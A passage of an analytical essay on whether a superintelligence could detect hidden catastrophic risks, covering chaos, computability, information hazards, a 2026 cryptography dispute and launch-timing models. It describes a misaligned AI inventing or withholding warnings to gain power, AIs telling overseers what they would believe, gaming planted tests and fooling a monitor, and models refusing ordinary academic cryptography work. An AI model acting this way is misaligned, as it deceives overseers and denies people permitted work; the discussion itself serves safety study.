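| Concepts or physics nobody has | Nuclear weapons, as seen from 1890 | Faster theory | Observations that show the theory is true |

Nuclear winter belongs in the first row, because by 1975 scientists knew enough about burning cities and volcanic cooling to calculate the rough effect, several years before anyone did. Its severity is harder to establish, because measurements from ordinary fires only partly show how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

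A system that had read all of chemistry might have recognized the danger CFCs posed to the ozone layer a few years before Molina and Rowland did in 1974. Chemists had been studying in the laboratory how chlorine breaks down ozone since the 1930s, and by the early 1970s they also had measurements of CFCs in the air. The ozone hole would have been harder to predict, because it depended on reactions on the surfaces of ice particles in polar clouds, which the models of the time left out. People discovered it by measuring the ozone over Antarctica.

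Predicting the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb required a measurement, though reasoning would have shown which one to make. Physicists could calculate from the masses of the nuclei that a neutron needs roughly 2.5 to 3 million electronvolts of energy to split lithium-7 and release tritium. Neutrons from the bomb's fusion reactions carry up to about 14 million, so the reaction was possible. Physicists couldn't calculate from the masses how often it would happen, but they could have measured that safely with a small sample and a beam of fast neutrons.

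The case against mirror bacteria began with reasoning from known facts. Biologists already knew that immune systems rely on molecular shape, and that a few nutrients are identical to their mirror images and so could feed both ordinary and mirror organisms. They are less certain how well mirror bacteria would grow in soil or in a human body. Researchers can safely study separate mirror molecules, but the decisive experiment would require making the organism they are worried about.

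None of the four cases falls in the last two rows, but this is weak evidence that such dangers are rare. A danger that requires an unknown concept could not be on the list, so the list makes a superintelligence's task look easier than it may be.

### Dangers beyond human understanding

The last row combines two senses of "unknowable" that Torres (2016) separates in *A New Doomsday Argument*. A danger is unknowable relative to present knowledge if science has not advanced far enough to reveal it, and unknowable relative to the human mind if human science could never reveal it.

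Torres illustrates the difference with a particle collider. Suppose an experiment planned for six years from now is dangerous, but physicists need Theory X to see why, and developing it will take them ten years. With faster research, they could have the theory in time. Now suppose they would instead need Theory Z to see the danger, and it depends on concepts that human brains cannot form. More time would not help them, but a mind with a wider range of concepts might see the problem.

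Torres argues for the second kind by analogy with chipmunks, which cannot form the concept of an electron or know that they are missing anything. Human brains also evolved, so Torres sees no reason to think they can form every concept needed to understand every danger.

Nuclear weapons are a better example of the first kind than the one Torres gives, which is the link between fossil fuels and climate change. In 1890 nobody knew that atoms had nuclei, so even the closest reading of the published literature would not have produced the idea of a chain reaction. Torres says the climate link was unknowable in the early twentieth century, but Arrhenius had calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896.

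The comparison with chipmunks is also weaker than it looks, because people have language, mathematics and instruments. Physicists work successfully with quantum theory even though nobody can picture what it describes. With pencil, paper and enough time, a person can follow any calculation step by step. Perhaps a superintelligence's ideas would be long and difficult for people but not impossible to understand.

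In practice, it might not matter much whether people could understand an idea in principle. Someone who checked one step every second, without sleeping, would need 317 years to check a proof of ten billion steps, so no human would ever understand the whole proof, even if each step were simple. One reader replied to Torres that even an idea people can grasp may go unnoticed, because it requires knowledge of several very different fields. Dangers of this sort seem more likely than dangers that no human could understand even in principle, and a superintelligence would be well suited to finding them.

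Torres concludes that people should raise their estimates of total risk because the universe could be full of hazards they cannot comprehend. That is possible, but the argument doesn't show how many of the incomprehensible things are dangerous. People can also cause a danger without understanding it, just as they burned wood for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone had the concept of oxygen.

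### What no program can decide about all programs

Some limits would apply to a superintelligence however clever it was. One is Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way.

No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send an order to launch missiles. To see why, take any program P and write a new program that runs P with its output blocked and sends the launch order if P finishes. The new program sends the order only if P finishes, so a procedure that could check every program for launch orders would also reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

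A real computer has limited memory, so in principle someone could examine every state it might enter. That is hopeless in practice, since even 300 bits of memory have 2^300 possible states.

The theorem is about judging all programs, which engineers never need to do. Yudkowsky points out that they make chips multiply correctly by using designs they can understand. Civil engineers design a particular bridge that they can show will carry a 30-ton lorry, and they leave a safety margin. They do not have to predict whether an arbitrary heap of steel would carry it. For chips, a computer can check a formal proof of correctness, which makes a proof of ten billion steps as reliable as one of ten.

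A superintelligence could verify much software, especially software it had designed to be verifiable. It would have more trouble with programs that others had written carelessly or deliberately obscured. A proof also covers only the properties someone specified. In 1930, a correct proof that CFCs were nontoxic and nonflammable would not have ruled out damage to the ozone layer.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

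In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses the weather as an example. Forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they become worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that time of year.

If the error doubles in a fixed time, then:

Useful forecast time = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

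Measurements 100 times more accurate make the initial error 100 times smaller. Since log₂ 100 is about 6.6, this extends the forecast by only about 6.6 times the period in which errors double. If errors doubled every two days, that would be about 13 days. Gaining another 13 days would require measurements 10,000 times more accurate than the original ones.

Pinball is even harder to predict. According to *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to arguments of this kind, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disc. Measuring the position 100 times more precisely therefore extends the prediction by fewer than three collisions. Even if a player knew the position to within the width of an atom, the error would exceed a centimetre by the twelfth collision. Quantum physics prevents anyone from eliminating the uncertainty.

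Heninger and Johnson note that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic process when they cannot predict its details. This means people can foresee some dangers in chaotic systems, such as nuclear winter. Nobody can forecast the weather in Moscow on a given day two months after a nuclear war, but climate scientists can estimate how much colder the average day would be. Prediction is harder when a system's statistics also change unpredictably, or when it can settle into very different patterns depending on how it starts. A superintelligence might find regularities in such systems that people have missed, but it could not recover information that chaos had destroyed.

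Chaos may also make people partly unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) mentions stories in which an AI says something to one person that slightly changes their tone with the next, setting off a long chain of events that the AI had planned. If errors grow at each step, no system could plan such a chain reliably. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, but they accept that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

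Strategic behavior also limits prediction, even where chaos does not. If a terrorist picks one of two targets by tossing a fair coin, no defender can expect to guess the target more than half the time. People also react to predictions. A government that learns its rival expects it to back down may stand firm. A superintelligence could estimate how often crises of a certain kind lead to war, perhaps much better than any diplomat, but still be unable to predict how the next one would end.

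### Experiments that are slow, or dangerous

A superintelligence could choose better experiments and learn more from each result, but some questions need a minimum amount of evidence. To be 95% confident that a harm affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 people, researchers need to observe about 30,000 people without seeing a case. If the harm takes decades to appear, as mesothelioma does, they also have to follow those people for decades.

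This way of testing doesn't work for existential risks. Suppose each run of a physics experiment might have a one in a million chance of destroying the world. Scientists would need about three million safe runs to be 95% confident that the true chance was lower than that. If the chance really were one in a million, one of those runs would probably destroy the world.

Natural events, such as cosmic rays and volcanic eruptions, sometimes provide the evidence that an experiment would. A system that knew every science well might find many more of these natural experiments. They are least likely to exist for technologies that create something entirely new, such as mirror bacteria, which as far as anyone knows have never occurred in nature.

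### Blind spots from human records

An AI that learns mainly from human writing may also pick up people's mistakes, as Mythos Preview's initial refusal to work on AES suggests. Records also contain little about things nobody thought worth measuring.

The dangers an AI misses matter more if people miss them too. Suppose experts miss 30% of serious dangers and an AI misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss 3%. But if the experts also miss every danger the AI misses, together they will miss 10%. Running a thousand copies of the AI would not correct a mistake that they had all learned from the same texts.

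Bostrom thought that artificial minds might easily avoid some human errors but make errors that "not even the most hapless human would make". If so, an AI could overlook a danger that seemed obvious to a nurse or a farmer. People and AI would then be more useful together than you would expect from their separate scores, because each would catch some of the other's mistakes.

A superintelligence could correct some errors in what it had read by looking for contradictions and running its own experiments. But it would be most likely to recheck beliefs that already looked doubtful. The beliefs that cause trouble are often ones that every source repeats, so it would have the least reason to check them.

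### Dangers from its own successors

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to lead to more advanced superintelligence, because it could design better hardware and improve its own code. It would then have to foresee dangers from a mind more capable than its own, which is the problem people face now.

Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that an AI improving itself may need to make a million consecutive changes to its code without causing a catastrophe. If each change independently had a one in a million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. To keep the total below 1%, the risk from each change would have to be about one in 100 million, which testing alone could hardly establish.

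They propose proving things about what the system is trying to do. Inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might have shown that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones, though nobody could have proved this way that it would beat Garry Kasparov. A superintelligence might similarly prove that its successor would keep the same goals without being able to predict what the successor would do. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because the system would choose a successor it could verify instead of judging every possible one.

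A plan to prove that a successor AI has the right goals suits software that somebody designed step by step. Today's leading models are trained instead, and their developers understand only part of what the training produces. A superintelligence that came out of such a process might not understand itself well enough to prove much about its successor. Even a successor proven to have exactly the right goals could invent a technology whose hazards neither system had the concepts to recognise.

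### Avoiding what nobody can predict

These limits may matter less than they seem, because a system doesn't have to predict a catastrophe in detail to avoid it. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader argued that people would ask an aligned AI for plans rather than predictions of unpredictable things, and that it would produce plans that did not rely on such predictions. For example, a defender who cannot guess which of two targets a terrorist will choose can protect both.

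*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if unpredictable systems made planning impossible, people could not plan either. It also gives an example of controlling a chaotic system instead of predicting it. A double pendulum, two rods joined end to end, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. Trying to control the climate or a whole society, however, could create new dangers.

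The reply works quite well for the four historical cases. Anyone who prevented nuclear war would have prevented nuclear winter without having heard of it. The Castle Bravo team could have assumed that all the lithium would react and prepared for a much larger explosion, just as the physicists of 1946 made pessimistic assumptions about nitrogen. CFCs had properties that justified watching them long before anyone understood the chemistry. A mirror bacterium clearly belongs in a dangerous class because it reproduces and might evade immune systems, even if nobody knows exactly what it would do.

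But broad classes also include harmless things, and avoiding a whole class can cause harm. Refusing CFCs in 1930 would have meant keeping refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. A system would have had to weigh that definite harm against a possible one it could not describe, and it might reasonably have chosen CFCs and monitored the atmosphere. Avoidance also doesn't help when the danger comes from doing nothing, as with an asteroid already heading for Earth.

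Caution does not protect against a dangerous action that looks ordinary, because a system can recognise a class of dangerous actions only by features it already knows to be dangerous. In 1890 manufacturers used uranium to colour glass, and even a very cautious system that knew everything then in print would have had no reason to restrict this use.

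## Would people believe a superintelligence's warning, and could the search itself do harm?

A superintelligence that found a hidden danger would still have to report it honestly, and people would have to believe the report and act on it. Szilard's colleagues dismissed him although he was right, and most doctors ignored William Rollins's warnings about X-rays. People might take a machine's warning more or less seriously than these, depending largely on whether they could check its claims.

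### What people can check

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long, but nobody had to read it all because it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks, as the Lean and Mathlib communities explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

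Mathematicians had to trust the checking program and confirm that the proved theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, but they did not need to trust Claude or follow its reasoning. Matthew Green, the cryptographer who commented on Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and AES, warns that formal proofs are very sensitive to the theorem's wording, so experts often have to check it. Checking the wording is fairly easy for a conjecture mathematicians have been stating for 167 years, but it would be much harder for a new theorem about the safety of a new machine.

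A warning about a unique catastrophe has no such checker. It is a claim about the world, so a proof can establish only that the disaster follows from certain assumptions. Waiting is not a useful test either, because the danger may still be coming after ten years without a disaster, and the disaster itself would confirm the warning too late for people to act on it.

| Claim | How people could check it | What they would still have to trust |
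|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | Run a proof checker | The checker and the wording of the theorem |
| A cipher is weak | Run the attack | Very little, if the attack finishes |
| A safety calculation uses a wrong number | Measure the number again | That the error matters |
| A chemical causes cancer after decades | Test animals, then follow exposed people | That animals are a good guide in the meantime |
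| A new technology will end civilisation | Test separate steps of the argument | That the steps combine as described |

A superintelligence could make its warning easier to check by dividing it into steps and putting the most doubtful one first. If it had warned the designers of Castle Bravo about the lithium-7 reaction, they could have tested that reaction and ignored the rest of its reasoning. This would work less well when a danger comes from many technologies interacting, because the conclusion may still be a matter of judgement even after every step has been tested and confirmed.

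A government can reasonably act on a warning it cannot confirm. A precaution that costs $10 billion is worth taking against a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 trillion, because the expected loss is $100 billion. But the estimate of the loss comes from whoever issues the warning, so an adviser whose claims nobody can check could justify almost any demand by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call the extreme version "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets Pascal's wallet by promising him an astronomical reward.

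### Invented and withheld warnings

A misaligned AI might have good reasons to make such demands. It could invent a danger that only it can manage, then ask for more computing power or control over laboratories. It could also attach a self-serving remedy to a true warning. This deception would be harder to catch, because everything people knew how to check would be correct.

Withholding a warning is even easier than giving a false one. Some dangers to people, such as mirror bacteria, would not harm a machine, so a system that aimed to get rid of people could leave them unmentioned. People can investigate a false warning, but if the system reports no hazards in a new technology, they can't tell whether it found none, did not look or chose not to mention them.

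An AI could mislead people without plotting anything. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, while people judge its work through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but its training rewarded answers that people rated as correct, and people watching the camera would rate "the diamond is safe" as correct. Training might therefore produce a system that reports what its overseers would believe instead of what it knows, and in 1950 such a system would have told people that CFCs were harmless.

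Researchers in "scalable oversight" look for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their overseers. In one method, debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read, while the AI debaters could read it and quote from it. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Developers could adapt this method to warnings by rewarding one AI for reporting dangers and another for refuting false reports or finding dangers the first had left out.

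But Khan's judges had an advantage that people judging a warning would lack, because a program confirmed that the debaters' quotations really came from the story. A debate about a technology nobody has built would have no such text to check against. The gap in ability between an AI and its overseer also matters. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports results from four games between an AI overseer and a stronger AI. At a gap of 400 Elo points, enough for a chess player to score about 91% against a weaker opponent, the overseer succeeded in about 52% of debates but only 9–14% of the other games, which included spotting a flaw that the stronger AI had hidden in code. The games are artificial, but a superintelligence could be much more than 400 points ahead of its overseers.

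Developers could also test a system's candour by planting known hazards in designs and counting how many it reports. A high score would show that the system can find such hazards and reported them in the test. It would be weaker evidence about unplanted hazards, because a system that recognised the test could report the planted ones and suppress the rest. Even an honest second AI checking the first might not help if it accepted what the first one told it, as Anthropic's monitor did when Mythos 5 claimed to be in a simulated environment.

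### Why being convinced proves little

People who cannot check a warning may judge it by how convincing it sounds. That was never a very good test, and AI is making it worse. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that leading models wrote political messages only marginally more persuasive than those written by people. But by June 2026 they had found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

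AI's ability to persuade has limits. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. A superintelligence's warning would be much more like the open conversation.

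Being convinced by a speaker is evidence for a claim only if the speaker is less convincing when wrong. As an invented example, suppose you initially give a warning a 10% chance of being true. A clumsy adviser convinces 60% of listeners when it is right and 10% when it is wrong, so if it convinces you, your estimate should rise to 40%. A brilliant adviser convinces 95% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong, so if it convinces you, your estimate should rise only to 10.5%. The second adviser is more persuasive, but being convinced by it is almost no evidence that the warning is true.

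In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Khan and colleagues, however, found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Both findings make sense if persuasive skill helps people reach the truth mainly when both sides have it. Someone who hears an alarming case from an AI could at least ask another AI to argue the opposite and see whether its case is equally convincing.

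### When people ignore a true warning

Distrust of persuasive machines also has a downside. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve human reasoning overall, but they worry that society will fail to take important new ideas seriously. Heliocentrism and the theory of evolution upset the social order of their day, and AI might produce several equally disruptive ideas in the space of a few years.

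They give three reasons why people might ignore such ideas: institutions change slowly, some groups have an interest in keeping outdated methods, and people may become stubborn. Once people know that AI can argue well for anything, they may stop listening to its arguments, much as those who know about deepfakes can dismiss a genuine photograph. This is a sensible response to the brilliant adviser above, but it also leads people to reject true warnings.

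Vested interests would also have AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that anyone could soon have the equivalent of an army of the best lawyers, lobbyists and marketers. The makers of leaded petrol paid for decades of research to defend their product. With AI, a similar company could produce a thousand plausible objections to a warning in an afternoon, and officials short of time would have to choose between conflicting advice they did not fully understand.

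Experts are sometimes confident and wrong even when lobbyists play no part. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb would "never go off", and that he was speaking as an expert in explosives. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, but his expertise was in chemical explosives, and it misled him about a bomb that worked on a different principle. Experts judging a superintelligence's warning would often be in this position, because an unidentified danger is likely to lie outside what they already know.

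MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI fact-checkers could earn trust by building strong track records. They take encouragement from Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts. It seems to work better than earlier fact-checking systems, partly because it quickly gives an explanation instead of only a warning.

A track record is the most promising of these remedies, though it works best for claims that resemble the ones in the record. If a system has been right about 1,000 software flaws, people have good reason to believe it about the next one. The record is weaker support for a warning about a unique catastrophe, which is a different kind of claim, and a misaligned system could tell the truth 1,000 times so that people would believe a later lie. Still, a long record would let people rule out simple incompetence, which they could not do for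 a system they had never tested.

### Knowledge that helps attackers

If people do believe the warning, spreading it could cause the disaster. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard can lie in detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or in a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Even drawing attention to an idea that is already public can be hazardous, because it shows people which of many ideas is worth pursuing.

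For example, Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. He kept the method to himself, but after McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs. Nobody is known to have built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is hard to get. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily people could make them.

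Nielsen thinks this problem goes deeper than careless publication. He argues that deep understanding of nature is inherently dual-use, with both beneficial and destructive applications. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Physicists could not have learned enough for the beneficial uses without also learning what they needed for the weapons. On this argument, a superintelligence that understood the world well enough to find every route to catastrophe would also have instructions for causing one.

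Nielsen doubts that training the system to withhold dangerous findings would work for long. Somebody has to decide which truths are too dangerous to share, and armed forces, open-source developers and idealists who value understanding for its own sake would each decide differently. Guardrails are also cheap to remove once a model's weights are public. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

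Nielsen's argument is strong for physics and biology in general, but some of the dangers a search might find would be more useful to an attacker than others. The discovery that CFCs destroy ozone was almost useless to terrorists, who would have needed a worldwide industry and decades to exploit it, but it gave everyone else a reason to stop using them. Publishing the mechanism mostly helps when people would otherwise cause the harm unknowingly, as with CFCs. Publication is most hazardous when a few people could cause the harm deliberately and cheaply and nobody has a defence.

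Mirror bacteria are an intermediate case. The scientists who warned about them publicized a possible weapon, but they also alerted the laboratories most likely to create the bacteria by mistake.

### The dispute over cryptography research

In December 2026 these questions became a practical dispute about weaknesses AI had found in cryptography. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA, which breaks codes for the United States and also protects the government's own, referred in its warning to discoveries by American AI companies.

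Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were moving their own systems to the new cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

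Outsiders could not check any of this. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the companies named no affected algorithm and that the official warnings seemed to conflict. In its own warning, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but a joint statement it issued the same day with two other bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

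People acted on the warning anyway. Google and the software organisation Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). People evidently can act on a warning they cannot check when the messenger is known for expertise and a remedy already exists. Those conditions would be hard to meet for an entirely new kind of danger.

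The larger argument was about whether the research should continue. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer. They had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had been holding back such work since October and that Google's had practically stopped in November.

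The same sources said the NSA was also considering stricter rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026) reports that the agency said on 8 December it was "not slowing down advances in technology". *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

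The argument for restricting such research is that an attack is most dangerous before people have replaced the weak system. VandeHei reports that officials feared China might steal the work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how the research proceeds and who sees the results. The companies have also restricted what their customers can do. Anthropic now forbids using Claude to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and expects its safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models.

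Shafi Goldwasser, who won computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts part of this case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She thinks discoverers should disclose threats to working systems carefully, and may need to withhold details while others prepare a repair. But she objects to slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived years of open attack, and she argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The security expert Christopher Soghoian similarly told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

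The joint statement supports them on one point, since two companies found such weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that a third group could too. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the academic cryptographer Paul Grubbs (2026) describes how AI safeguards can hinder defenders. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate. But engineers need the best models to work out which systems a new attack affects and to design replacements, and Anthropic concedes that its safeguards may block some permitted work, including the design of new cryptography. Colleagues have told Grubbs that models now refuse ordinary academic tasks they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Even if the safeguards affect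 only a small share of all sessions, they could affect a large share of those that matter to cryptographers. Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that small firms and independent researchers won't get.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to gain. A codebreaking agency benefits from knowing about flaws that others don't. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption, and Grubbs wants to keep a research tool. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but outsiders who cannot see the findings have little else to judge them by.

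How much to disclose depends on how quickly people can respond. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance each year of finding a flaw on its own, and quietly replacing the weak systems takes three years. The rival then has a 49% chance of finding the flaw before the replacement is finished. Now suppose a public warning without details doubles the rival's yearly chance to 40%, because the rival knows there is something to find. If the warning also frightens everyone into finishing within a year, the rival's overall chance falls to 40%. If the work still takes three years, it rises to 78%. Publishing the full method would give the rival the attack immediately.

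For cryptography, a prompt warning that leaves out the method looks like the best choice, provided people act on it. The companies and the government did roughly this, though only after months of private talks. The pause on research is harder to defend, because it also slows the defenders' understanding and its value depends on rivals being far behind.

The choice would be harder for a superintelligence that discovered a cheap way to kill billions of people. Cryptographers already had replacement standards when the warning came. If there were no defence to install, a public warning would increase the chance that someone found the method without making people safe any sooner. Telling only a few trusted people would avoid that, but they might lack the expertise to judge whether the AI was right, and those best able to find a mistake might be among the people it was not allowed to tell.

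## Should unidentified risks hasten or delay superintelligence, and what protects against them?

If a superintelligence could find dangers that people miss, delaying it leaves people exposed to those dangers for longer. But launching a superintelligence could itself cause a catastrophe, and developers who wait may be able to make it safer. Whether unidentified risks are a reason to hurry depends on whether a delay would add more risk than it removes.

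### What a delay costs

Waiting adds to background risk, while launching the first superintelligence is a transition risk, which people run only once. If survival is all that matters, a delay is worthwhile when it lowers the transition risk by more than the background risk it adds. More exactly, it is worthwhile if:

(1 − background risk added) × (1 − launch risk later) > 1 − launch risk now

Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from unforeseen risks over a century, or about 0.034% a year if every year is equally dangerous. At that rate, a ten-year delay adds about 0.34 percentage points of risk. If technology moves ten times faster during the delay, those ten years contain a century's worth of hazards and add about 3.3 percentage points.

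Suppose that launching a superintelligence now would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. At the normal speed, waiting ten years would lower the overall risk if safety research brought that 10% below about 9.7%. At the tenfold speed, research would have to bring it below 6.9%. A research field making any real progress could probably reach the first threshold, and perhaps the second. Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate for unknown risks is much lower, at 1 in 1,000, which implies that a ten-year delay would add a risk of only 0.01%.

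A superintelligence might also remove dangers already identified. Ord's estimates of the risks from everything except AI add up to roughly 9% a century, with more than a third of that from unforeseen risks. Counting all these non-AI risks, a ten-year delay adds about 0.9% risk at the normal speed and 9% at the tenfold speed. In the faster case, safety research would have to cut the launch risk from 10% to roughly 1% to justify the wait.

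These figures assume that a superintelligence would remove all of the background risk. If it removed only half, a delay would do half as much harm. A superintelligence would probably miss some dangers, and it might create others by speeding up technology or building its own successors. Those new dangers are part of the risk of launching it, so unidentified risks are a reason for caution as well as for haste.

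The figures also hold only if developers use the delay to make the system safer. A pause in which nobody did safety research would only add risk. But most of Ord's unforeseen risks come from technologies that don't exist yet, so a pause that slowed those technologies too would add less risk than calculated.

### One percentage point a year

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of AI alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. On those figures, people should delay superintelligence as long as all other existential risks together add less than about one percentage point a year.

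Based on Ord's estimates, natural risks add only 0.0001 percentage points to existential risk each year, and nuclear war and climate change add about 0.001 each. McAleese concludes that the strongest argument for haste comes from other new technologies, such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology, which people might not handle safely without help.

Including those technologies and the unforeseen risks, Ord's estimates come to only about 0.09 points a year, a tenth of the threshold. At the tenfold speed they come to 0.9 points, almost level with it. But the threshold should be nearer two points, because if a launch has an even chance of ending in disaster, about half the futures that a background catastrophe would destroy would have been lost anyway.

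The weak part of this argument is the one-point figure, which amounts to assuming that alignment will take about fifty years to solve. McAleese expected progress to slow as the easiest problems were solved, but he also expected more researchers to join and their work to become more relevant as the design of the first superintelligence became clearer. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out. Delay could also make AI more dangerous if computing hardware kept improving during it, because developers could make sudden, large advances when they resumed.

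*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* at least makes its guesses explicit. An earlier discussion, *differential technological development some early thinking*, says we would mainly need to know how large the other risks are compared with the risk from AI, how much advanced AI would change them, and how much less prepared people would be if AI arrived sooner. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these.

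### The best date for people now alive

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers which launch date would be best for people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die during a heart operation but is also in danger without it.

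His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If everyone had the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. A launch with probability x of killing everyone would raise life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

On this measure, the launch is therefore worth any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

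Bostrom next considers waiting, with the launch risk falling over time while people continue to die at 2.5% a year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. The best delay is short when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little. With no safety progress, launching immediately is best in this model even at a 95% risk.

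Other assumptions change these results. In the example that starts at 20%, the wait lengthens from eight months to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. The wait disappears if they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good.

Unidentified risks add little to the case for haste, which comes almost entirely from ageing and disease. A person's 2.5% yearly chance of dying is more than seventy times Ord's yearly figure for unforeseen risks.

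### The calculation he left out

In the paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. In the version he posted on a forum, he says he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but left that for future work that "might never get done".

A rough version needs only a small change to his model. Let m be the yearly background risk to humanity, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the launch risk (about 0.105 if it falls by a tenth each year). Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if developers launch when:

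Launch risk = m ÷ (m + r)

| Aim | Yearly danger while waiting | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait if AI risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest life for people now alive | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Human survival, counting only unforeseen risks | 0.034% | 0.3% | 39 years |
| The same, with technology ten times faster | 0.34% | 3% | 18 years |
| Human survival, counting all risks except AI | 0.09% | 0.9% | 30 years |
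| The same, with technology ten times faster | 0.9% | 8% | 9 years |

The first row uses Bostrom's formula, and the others use Ord's estimates. The results depend heavily on the aim. Someone who cares only about people now alive would accept a 19% risk of killing everyone, while someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait years or decades.

The long waits are less certain than they look because they require safety research to keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year for decades. If progress stopped, launching at once would be best under the formula, because it assumes that only a superintelligence will ever remove the background risk. The faster rows also assume that AI safety research does not speed up along with everything else. If it did speed up, developers would launch at the same risk as in the corresponding slower rows, after about a tenth of the wait.

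### When to pause

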